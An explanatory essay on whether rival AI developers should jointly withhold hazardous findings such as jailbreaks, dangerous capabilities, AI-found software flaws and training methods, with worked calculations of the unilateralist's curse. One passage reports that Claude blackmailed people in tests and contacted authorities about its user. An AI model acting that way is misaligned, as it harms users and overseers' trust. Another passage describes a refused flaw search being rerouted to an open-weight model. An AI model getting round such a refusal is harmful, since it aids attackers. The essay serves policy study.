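# Coordination Among Rival AI Developers on Withholding Hazardous Findings

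## What a hazardous finding is and who can reveal it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their models before release, and some of what they learn could help people cause serious harm. A test may show that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks, or the model may find an unknown flaw in software that most websites run on. The developer must then choose whether to publish the result, share it with a few chosen parties, or keep it secret. Rivals complicate this choice because they build similar models and run similar tests, so one company may withhold a result that another is about to post online.

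Suppose six developers are each testing an unreleased model, and within the same month two of them independently find the same way to break into a system that hospitals use to store patient records. Neither knows the other has found it. Each could publish the attack, which would warn the hospitals but also show attackers how to carry it out. Each could instead tell only the system's maker, its own government or the other developers, and trust them to keep it secret. Each could also tell the public that something is wrong with hospital records without giving details, or tell no one. The other four developers have not found the attack, but their next models might. Even asking a rival whether it has the same result, which is the simplest step towards an agreement, reveals part of the result.

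On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the researchers had told the US government and would not publish their methods.

### Four kinds of finding

A hazardous finding is a true result whose spread could help someone cause serious harm, whatever the finder intended. The result must be true because an attack that does not work is of no use to a criminal. The definition refers to spread because the harm depends on who learns the result. For example, the same report of a software flaw lets the maintainers repair it and lets a thief break in.

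A result can also become hazardous long after someone first notes it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, to a 2024 outside security audit. PHP's security team knew of no way to take over a server with it, could not agree on a repair and let the work stall for months. The flaw drew serious attention only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026), published that October, lists it as one of two critical flaws that let an attacker without a login run code on a server under the right conditions.

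Hazardous findings in AI come in four kinds, which differ mainly in what an outsider gains from them and who can fix the problem.

One kind of hazardous finding is a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone with access to the model can use the jailbreak. The developer can usually respond by retraining the model or filtering its traffic. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

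Another kind of hazardous finding is evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area. Such evidence doesn't include instructions for an attacker, but rivals, thieves and governments can learn from it that the capability is possible and which company has it.

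Another kind of hazardous finding is a flaw that a model has found in an outside system, such as the hospital software above. The finder cannot repair it alone. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) puts the PHP fix at about 200 modified files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, all of which had to be ready before attackers learned where to look. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are also flaws in outside systems, but they are even harder to fix because they lie in the underlying mathematics, so the affected systems have to move to different cryptography.

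The last kind is a research method that would give others the capability, such as a training recipe that lets a small model do what only a very large one could do before. Nobody can patch a method, and it remains usable after the model it was first used on is gone. The same recipe usually makes harmless models cheaper too, so withholding it also deprives others of something useful. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gathered estimates of how fast the gains from such methods accumulate. One estimate was that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every 8.4 months. Another was that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall roughly a thousandfold within five years.

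These kinds only partly match the industry's categories. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers run together, has its members share three categories of information, which are set out in *FMF Information Sharing*. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. "Capabilities of concern" are AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, and the examples given are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, so this category is largely news about attackers, and defenders gain most when it spreads. Neither a flaw in somebody else's software nor a research method fits any of the three well. A member could perhaps pass on the PHP flaws as proof of an offensive cyber capability, but proof of the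 capability is a different thing to share from the flaws themselves, which are more dangerous.

### Four degrees of disclosure

Publishing a finding reveals all of it to everyone. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

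Restricted sharing means passing a finding to chosen recipients, such as rival firms or a government, while keeping it from the public. The PHP flaws are an example. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, security researchers and infrastructure firms to prepare protections before the flaws became public. This kind of agreement, to keep a finding secret until a set date while somebody prepares defences, is called an embargo. OpenAI then proposed a standard procedure for flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that this procedure lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース11選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest, lists the five stages: the maintainers verify and repair the flaw, affected organisations get time to prepare, government agencies join in, suppliers ready the updates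 for each product, and everyone helps to spread the fix once it is public.

Some announcements disclose that a finding exists but withhold the details needed to reproduce it. Examples are the joint statement on cryptography and OpenAI's remark about Astra's threshold. Such announcements prompt defenders to act, but they also let every capable attacker know that the finding is worth searching for.

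Full silence is what it sounds like. It leaves no public record, so nobody outside the companies can say how often developers choose it.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the result, which reduces misuse but also slows legitimate research. A developer can also share different amounts with different audiences, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they gave the government an early report and the public a few paragraphs.

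### Who can reveal a finding

The most obvious parties are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and have review processes that may delay or suspend a release. Since March 2025 the members have had a voluntary agreement to share findings with one another. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that the Forum publishes some information on its website and keeps a private channel for the rest.

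Membership does not determine how open a company is. Meta, one of the six, released a large open-weight model in October 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), though people had to apply for access to the weights. Such a release can disclose more than any paper, because if the model has a dangerous capability, everyone who downloads it gets that capability, even if the developer never disclosed it.

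Several developers outside the Forum could reach the same findings. One is xAI (the maker of Grok), which FORSMILE listed in October 2026 as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Others are the Chinese laboratories and open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Reflection, which released its first open model a day after Meta's. Some outsiders have their own groups. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported that more than 30 companies had joined a security alliance without the three leading developers of closed models. The Forum knows that its circle is too small, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 said that it meant to try sharing with other frontier companies. If training costs keep falling as Kembery expected, the number of developers able to reach such findings will grow faster than the membership of any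 group.

Outside evaluators see hazardous findings early because their job is to look for them. FORSMILE reported that Anthropic has given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the same kind of access as its own employees. Rival developers can also discover weaknesses in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Security firms make hazardous findings too. Calif, a small firm, found a critical PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently discovered the same flaw.

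Governments usually receive hazardous findings from others, but they can also reveal them. The US government referred to the cryptographic weaknesses in an announcement on December 2, three days before the two companies said anything in public. Governments can also use what they learn, since their intelligence services break into computers too. How much they learn depends largely on the companies. The Forum's slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, in which a company files an incident report with an authority after something has gone wrong (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). A hazardous finding is often made before anything has gone wrong, so a duty to report incidents may not cover it.

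Individual employees can also reveal a finding. An employee who thinks the public deserves to know can publish in an evening what a company has guarded for months, and one with worse motives can sell it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI in October 2026. A promise between two companies restrains such people only as far as each company's security and the loyalty of its staff allow.

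### Why silence is a shared good

Keeping a hazardous finding secret benefits everyone the secrecy protects, whether or not they helped to maintain it. Clean air is also a shared benefit, but one polluting factory makes the air only slightly worse, so the restraint of the others still helps. With a hazardous finding, any one holder can end the secrecy for all, and if five developers withhold the finding but a sixth publishes it, the restraint of the five achieves almost nothing. A developer that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone.

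This can happen without bad faith. Well-meaning parties can judge the same finding differently, and when any one of them can act alone for all, the act happens more often than it should (the unilateralist's curse). Carelessness can also cause it, as the end of the PHP embargo showed. By Pearlman's count, a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks. Then, on Tuesday, October 20, catalogue numbers for the flaws began to appear on internet forums. Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack. On Wednesday morning Chainguard, a software supplier, released ready-built packages containing the fix, from which a skilled reader could work out the flaw. PHP's maintainers released their patches that day and posted information earlier than planned, while companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

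Krazit (2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*) judged that the group almost kept the embargo, which seems fair. The ten weeks were long enough to write the repair. Still, the firm that had found one of the flaws was among those that failed to keep the embargo, even though all the participants wanted it to hold and had an end date in view. Rival AI developers who agree to keep a finding quiet may have no patch coming and no date when they can stop.

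They also face a difficulty that the PHP group mostly escaped. Four of the six developers do not yet have the finding, and their silence matters as much as that of the two who do, but they cannot promise to withhold a result they have never heard of. The two finders can either tell the other four, which means more people know the secret, or say nothing and hope that whoever finds it next will also withhold it.

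### The 2018 proposal for selective sharing

The idea that AI developers might share dangerous results only with one another is older than the Forum. Brundage and colleagues put it forward in February 2018, in a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before. At the time, machine learning researchers published nearly everything, and when they held something back it was usually to keep a competitor from beating them to a result. Brundage and colleagues asked whether the field should sometimes delay or withhold results for security, as computer security researchers already did with unpatched flaws. Two of the report's 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic.

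One proposal was for "sharing regimes that favor safety and security". Companies in other industries already exchanged news of cyberattacks through bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. In an AI version, particularly hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, would be shared only with organisations that met certain criteria. These might include having established security routines and accepting random inspections by other members or by an outside agency with agreed powers. Members would study each capability together, which would keep some of the benefit of having many people examine a problem, and would publish it if they concluded that wider release did no harm.

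The 2018 proposal was tentative and left the hardest questions open, including what to share, how to tell who was trustworthy, and how rivals could come to trust each other enough to take part. It warned that companies might use fear of misuse as cover for ordinary commercial secrecy. It also said that limiting the spread of AI code was unlikely to fully prevent misuse on its own, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could steal what they wanted. The Forum has since built the sharing channel. Its published admission criteria call for evidence of companies' safety processes but include nothing like the random inspections suggested in 2018.

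## When withholding a finding does more good than publishing it

An agreement among rivals to withhold findings makes it easier for companies to pass off commercial secrecy as caution, as Brundage and colleagues feared. The firms that decide what counts as hazardous also benefit when a bad result stays private. Such an agreement is worth having only if withholding a finding together leads to less harm than either publishing it or telling only the people who can fix the problem.

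### How true information causes harm

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard catalogue of these harms, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom used the term "data hazard" for specific details that create such a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working jailbreak prompt is another example. An idea hazard can create a risk even without the details. The idea of a fission bomb may be all that a well-equipped state needs, because its own scientists can work out the rest. A developer's announcement that its model can break into servers is also an idea hazard.

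An attention hazard can also arise when somebody points to a danger that is already public knowledge. An attacker has many methods to choose from, so any hint about which ones work shortens the search. Bostrom noted that secrecy can give the same hint, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder on it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

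Bostrom also sorted hazards by the kind of harm they do. In an enemy hazard, the information strengthens someone who may attack us. In a competitiveness hazard, it strengthens a business rival, and in an embarrassment hazard, it damages a reputation. A development hazard is progress in a whole field that creates dangerous abilities, as nuclear physics did before 1945. One result can fit several types. Suppose a developer learns that its model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent. Publishing the details would help a poisoner, help the developer's competitors, and embarrass its managers. Only the first effect gives the public a reason to want the details withheld.

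Bostrom did not estimate how common these harms are or compare them with the benefits of openness, and he thought the best response to a hazard was often to ignore it. So a developer cannot justify withholding a finding just by showing that it is hazardous, and must compare the consequences of publishing and withholding it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Published research can help people misuse a technology, and it can help others guard against the misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes several factors that determine which effect is larger. Publication helps attackers little if they lack the skill to use the result or would have learned it anyway. It helps defenders a lot if it sets more people to work on a fix, if a good fix is possible, and if the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

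Publishing a hazardous finding helps moderately skilled attackers the most, because the most skilled may find the result themselves and the least skilled cannot use it. AI agents probably enlarge this middle group, since they supply skill that users lack.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the flawed records software from the earlier example, and that attackers who learn of the flaw break into every hospital without a fix. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find the flaw within a year if everyone who knows about it stays silent. Let *f* be the share of hospitals that would install a fix in time if somebody published the flaw today. Silence then leads to *p* × 1,000 break-ins on average, and publication leads to (1 − *f*) × 1,000. Silence does less harm when

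*p* < 1 − *f*

Withholding the finding does more good only when the chance that attackers find the flaw unaided is smaller than the share of hospitals that publication would leave exposed. If that chance is 20% and only 30% of hospitals would install a fix in time, withholding the finding leads to 200 break-ins and publishing it leads to 700. If 90% would install the fix in time, publishing leads to 100 break-ins and is the better choice.

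Telling only the software's maker may be better still. Suppose the maker needs two months to prepare an update that 90% of hospitals will then install in time, and attackers have a 5% chance of learning of the flaw during those two months. The expected number of break-ins is then 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100, or 145, compared with 200 if the finder never tells anyone and 700 if the finder publishes before a fix is ready.

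Real cases are messier, but in this calculation an agreement among developers can lower *p* by stopping its members from publishing. It doesn't stop outsiders from finding the flaw themselves (independent rediscovery), and it raises *f* only if the members also tell someone who can write the fix.

### Whether software's disclosure habits suit AI

Security researchers commonly publish software flaws, often after giving the maker time to repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that people debating whether to publish AI research had borrowed concepts and conclusions from this tradition. They agreed that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may well be looking for the same flaw, the maker can usually write a patch, and an update can reach millions of machines. But they argued that nobody could assume the same of AI research, because its misuse often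 exploits weaknesses that have no patch. If a paper explains how to imitate a person's voice from a short recording, no update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

By this reasoning, the decision to disclose flaws that AI finds in ordinary software should be easy, since patches for them exist, but even that decision became harder in 2026.

One reason to withhold findings is the number of software flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Small projects can't bring in that kind of help. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reported that the maintainer of rclone, a free file-copying tool, received about 20 security reports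 in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

Attackers have also become faster. Willison relayed an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps to maintain the programming language OCaml. The project normally takes a few days to handle a security flaw, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes of one patch going up for discussion, somebody was probing a website for the flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that an AI agent could locate the flaw from a rough idea of it, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an agent to find it. If so, announcing a flaw while withholding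 the details protects much less than it used to, at least for ordinary software.

Some attackers can find a flaw without hearing a rumour that it exists. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the attack as a way around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their errors probably hindered them, and the maker issued a patch after Google reported the flaw to it. AI developers could not have prevented this attack by staying silent, but Google's warning to the maker helped to end it.

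Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reported that the first attack on a flaw came, on average, seven days before the patch existed. That average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, so we can't infer from it how many others stay unknown. But when attackers already know about a flaw, withholding it keeps only defenders from learning about it.

Other evidence is less alarming. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. This is roughly in line with the growth in disclosed flaws, so attackers do not seem to be exploiting a much larger share of them. The flaws may be getting more serious, though. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) noted that those found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code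 on somebody else's machine. Hendrix and Faler mentioned that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the flood of patches had peaked, and that the security firm Dataminr doubted whether a wave of breaches was coming.

Shevlane and Dafoe's caution looks justified, although AI has also changed the balance within software, where they thought disclosure often worked. Slow repairs lower *f*, which favours silence, while quick attackers raise *p*, which favours publication. When both happen at once, the worst choice is a long silence in which nobody works on a repair. The handling of the PHP flaws came close to this, as about half the time between report and patch passed before a coordinated repair began. According to a timeline from the security firm Wiz, reproduced by Willison (2026), Wiz reported its findings on August 24, PHP's team acknowledged them and started on a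 coordinated fix on September 21, and the patch came out on October 21.

### How the answer differs by kind of finding

A jailbreak of a closed model is the simplest case. The developer can fix the model without waiting for users to install anything, so the finder should tell the developer, wait for the fix and then publish. The same prompt may work on rivals' models, so telling the rivals can protect their users too. No such fix is possible for an open-weight model, so publishing the prompt mostly helps attackers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post by a participant in the MATS research programme, argued that companies keep too much safety work to themselves, but still said they should not release successful jailbreaks of capable models already in public use.

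A developer that finds evidence of a dangerous capability should usually disclose that the capability exists but withhold the prompts and tools that bring it out, which governments and defenders don't need. Disclosing that much still carries an idea hazard, which shrinks as other developers catch up. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, to be comparable. The company Aisle had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Reproducing a result is easier than finding it, so the availability of GPT-5.5 is the stronger evidence that withholding Mythos kept little from anyone who could use GPT-5.5.

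The case for withholding a finding may last longer when it concerns biological weapons. Defences such as vaccines take years to develop and distribute, so there is good reason to withhold the details even after other developers have reached the same capability.

When a developer finds a flaw in an outside system, the best choice is usually to tell only the people who can repair it and delay publication briefly. The length of the delay should depend on the state of the technology. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), an executive at Google Cloud, expected that programmers would eventually use these models as they write code, making software harder to exploit than ever, but warned of a "critical window of risk" before then. If deSouza is right, developers have most reason to withhold flaws during the next few years. Once defenders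 can patch flaws as fast as attackers can find them, prompt publication should again be the better policy.

Research methods are the hardest findings to judge, because there is no patch to wait for and defenders may want the method as much as attackers do. The forum post gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers meant it to make models safer, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more powerful models. It would have been hard to predict whether publishing the method would be a mistake.

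Withholding a method can only delay others, perhaps not for long. Kembery suggested that as frontier models grow and begin to automate AI research, they could quickly reduce the computing power that others need to reach dangerous capabilities. Bostrom described a similar problem in military research. If a country can't keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, inventing faster may only speed up both sides. It might do better to slow its research, and Bostrom noted that investing less in discovery is an alternative to secrecy. For some training methods, then, deciding whether to look for them may matter more than deciding whether to publish them.

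### What joint silence costs

When one company withholds a finding, another may still warn the people at risk. An agreement among all the companies that hold the finding removes that possibility. If the companies have misjudged the danger, or attackers already have the finding, the people at risk may get no warning.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a related case for openness. The company, which hosts open-weight models and so has an interest in the question, argues that closed code leaves only one organisation to find and fix its flaws, while attackers with AI are increasingly able to discover them from outside. It says open models narrow the gap by giving defenders the same class of tools. Madhavapeddy's experience counts partly against this, since an open-weight model did the search that a closed one had refused. Tools alone also don't give defenders time. The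 maintainer of rclone was already using AI to sort the reports and draft fixes, but the reports still took up a huge amount of time.

Another drawback is that outside researchers can't check a withheld finding. The essay on Mythos suggested that Anthropic had commercial reasons for its caution. The model was very expensive to run, the company did not seem to have the resources for a general release, and hinting at hidden abilities could raise its valuation. These are guesses about motive, and the essay accepted that the danger from such models was real. Still, outsiders had no good way to settle the matter from Anthropic's word alone. Rivals are normally well placed to expose an exaggerated claim, but under a joint agreement they may have promised to say nothing. The companies could reduce this problem without publishing by giving an independent body such as the AI Security Institute enough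 access to test their claims.

Secrecy also keeps useful safety research inside one firm. The forum post calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or want a head start if the law becomes stricter. It may even hide a safety technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. Meanwhile, a rival may release a model that the technique would have made safer.

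The evidence that companies withhold findings is thin and mixed. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its work relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former colleague, recalled pushback on several such projects. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had embargoed "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months. Two Anthropic researchers described a good deal of freedom to publish. The post's writer thought ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably explained most of the unpublished work.

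*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, and blamed business incentives. But the figure for academic papers was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the main explanation. The count also covers only what companies published, so it doesn't show how much they knew and held back.

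Rivals could ease the hoarding problem by sharing safety research privately among themselves. The forum post's writer suggested in the replies that company lawyers might approve this more readily than publication, because it carries less risk of bad publicity. Private sharing would also keep the rivals from repeating one another's work, but universities and developers outside the group would still get nothing.

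The last drawback is that a company can call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing. The forum post cites the ignition switches that General Motors fitted to about 2.5 million cars. The company knew the switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while someone was driving, but it didn't recall the cars until about ten years later. It eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. Disclosing the fault would have helped drivers protect themselves without giving anyone a weapon, so the silence fails the test. An AI developer that hides a dangerous fault in its own model could be in the same position, unless the details would help someone exploit the fault.

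Openness does hurt honest companies. One reply to the post pointed to Anthropic's reports that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and would sometimes contact the authorities about its user. Many news articles then vilified Claude, and the commenter thought the press had punished the only company that published such research. Another commenter blamed Anthropic for presenting the behaviour as a desirable feature, but a third quoted the report, in which the company had called it concerning. Someone also suggested that Anthropic could have avoided the problem by testing other companies' models as well. Rivals would then have a reason to cooperate on disclosure, because if they all published the same tests together, no single firm would stand out for its honesty. An agreement to bury the tests would also protect their reputations, though it could raise problems under competition law.

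Somebody therefore has to judge whether a withheld result is hazardous or merely awkward. The forum post urged support for the Frontier Model Forum, but a reply asked how many staff the Forum had, who they answered to and what its workshops had achieved. The post's writer conceded that the endorsement was too strong without independent evidence that the Forum was effective. The post also proposed letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a non-disclosure agreement. For each withheld result, they could ask who might use it to do harm, who could fix the problem if they knew about it, and whether anyone had told them.

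## Why one developer's decision to publish overrides the others' restraint

Any developer that holds a hazardous finding can end the secrecy for all, so the one with the most favourable view of publication decides for the rest. That developer is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits, which produces the unilateralist's curse.

Three Oxford researchers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, named the curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They give the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one mentions the work at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. They also give the real example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did,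 expecting that a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the chance of publication grows with the number of firms

Suppose all six developers from the earlier example have now found the attack on the hospital records system. All six want what is best for the public, and publication would have the same effect whichever of them did it. Let *V* be the true value of publication, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. No developer knows *V*, so each makes an estimate equal to *V* plus an error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Each developer publishes if its estimate is above zero.

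Let *p* now stand for the chance that a single firm's estimate is above zero when *V* is really negative. That firm stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* firms stay silent is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case somebody publishes, so the chance that at least one firm publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

To put numbers on this, suppose that *V* is −1 and that each firm's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error. A firm publishes only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With six firms, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^6, or about 65%. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of firms and other degrees of harm:

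| Firms holding the finding | *V* = −0.5 | *V* = −1 | *V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 6 | 89% | 65% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst for findings that are only somewhat harmful, because a modest error in judgment is enough to make publication look worthwhile. Developers are less likely to publish more harmful findings by mistake, but each additional developer that has such a finding still adds to the risk.

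A group like this often publishes findings it should withhold, but it hardly ever makes the opposite mistake. If *V* is +1, meaning publication would do good, the finding stays secret only if all six firms are too pessimistic. The chance of that is about 1 in 60,000.

Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated the value and paid too much. In the hospital example, the highest of the six estimates is on average about 1.27 above the truth. So when *V* is −1, the most optimistic firm will typically value publication at about +0.27, even though the average firm has judged it correctly. Unlike overpaying at an auction, a mistaken publication mostly harms people other than the one who made the mistake.

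### What happens when firms share their errors

The firms would do much better if they pooled their estimates and acted on the average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of six estimates has a standard deviation of only about 0.41. The firms would publish wrongly only if that average were too high by more than 1, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening. The earlier 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) notes that the simple average is the best joint estimate under these assumptions.

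Real rival developers build similar models and run similar tests, so their errors probably aren't independent, and they may all overlook the same danger. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a model in which each judge's error has one part that all the judges share and another part of its own. One voting rule they considered requires only a single approval, which is how publication works among rivals. As the shared part comes to dominate, a group of any fixed size behaves like a single judge.

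Li and Hai also measured how strongly errors were correlated among 28 language models that voted on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. The correlation between companies' judgments about publication could be quite different, but if it were also 0.6, the chance that at least one of the six firms publishes would fall from 65% to about 41%.

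Shared errors also make pooling less useful. At the same correlation, the chance that the pooled average is wrongly above zero rises from 0.7% to about 11%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula by which *n* judges whose votes have a correlation of γ are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. The six firms' estimates are then equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5, independent opinions. If all six firms made exactly the same error, they would wrongly publish 16% of the time whether they acted alone or together. Rivals therefore gain most from consulting one another when they have reached their views in different ways.

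### Three ways to defer to the group

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity. When several parties are working for the common good and any of them could act alone, each should hold back just often enough that the group no longer acts too often. They described three ways to follow it, which they called collective deliberation, meta-rationality and moral deference.

In collective deliberation, the parties share their data and reasoning in the hope of reaching agreement. Rival developers would first have to find out who else has the finding, and then reveal enough for everyone to weigh it. As Bostrom and colleagues pointed out, the parties may disagree about whether to share the information at all. Sharing it also gives more parties the power to publish. If only two firms know of the hospital attack, and they tell the other four so that all six can discuss it,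 the chance of publication rises from 29% to 65% if the discussion fails and every firm then follows its own judgment. The two firms could limit this risk by describing the likely harm and leaving out the method, but the other four would then have less to base a judgment on. Even if all six had the full information, they might still disagree, as fully informed people often do.

Meta-rationality requires no communication between firms. A firm that wants to publish considers the case in which none of the others would, because otherwise the finding will come out whatever it decides. If five capable rivals have examined the same finding and decided against publication, the firm has probably missed something. It should therefore publish only if its estimate of the net benefit is well above zero, just as a sensible bidder offers less than it thinks an item is worth.

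Bostrom and colleagues calculated how far above zero a firm's estimate should be before it publishes, assuming that the true values of findings vary around zero as widely as the firms' errors do. The best threshold is 0.54 for two firms and 1 for four. If four firms use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful hospital finding falls from 50% to about 9%. A finding with a true value of +1 would still be published about 94% of the time.

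However, each firm has to guess how many others have the finding. If all six have it but each believes that only one other does, they will all use the threshold of 0.54, and the chance of wrongful publication will be about 32%. The firms must also expect one another to use the same rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical parties cannot communicate, the best rule they can all follow is also an equilibrium, meaning that no party can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. But the proof assumes that all parties assign the same value to each outcome, and rival companies do not.

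A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, takes this reasoning further, pointing out that the curse in its basic form affects only naive parties, because rational ones would see that their choice matters only when everyone else is silent. This reasoning becomes circular, though. If every firm stays silent whatever it thinks, the others' silence is no evidence that publication is harmful, so each firm should go back to trusting its own judgment. The solution is for each firm that favours publication to publish only some of the time, at random.

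Suppose each of the six developers has an impression of a finding that is right 75% of the time, that good and harmful findings are equally common, and that wrongful silence is as bad as wrongful publication. By the post's method, a firm whose impression favours publication should publish about 36% of the time. Harmful findings then come out about 43% of the time, compared with 82% if every firm follows its own impression. A majority vote, with ties counting as silence, lowers the figure for harmful findings to about 4%, so reasoning alone can't replace talking to the other firms that hold the finding.

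The theory behind the post comes from a study of juries that must reach a unanimous verdict, just as rival developers must all stay silent for a finding to be withheld. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common when jurors vote strategically.

Companies may be capable of this kind of reasoning. Research on federal auctions, mentioned in the post, found that firms handled the winner's curse impressively well. But a firm that overpays at auction loses money and can bid lower next time. A developer that publishes a hazardous finding may never learn whether anyone used it, and may not face a similar choice again for years.

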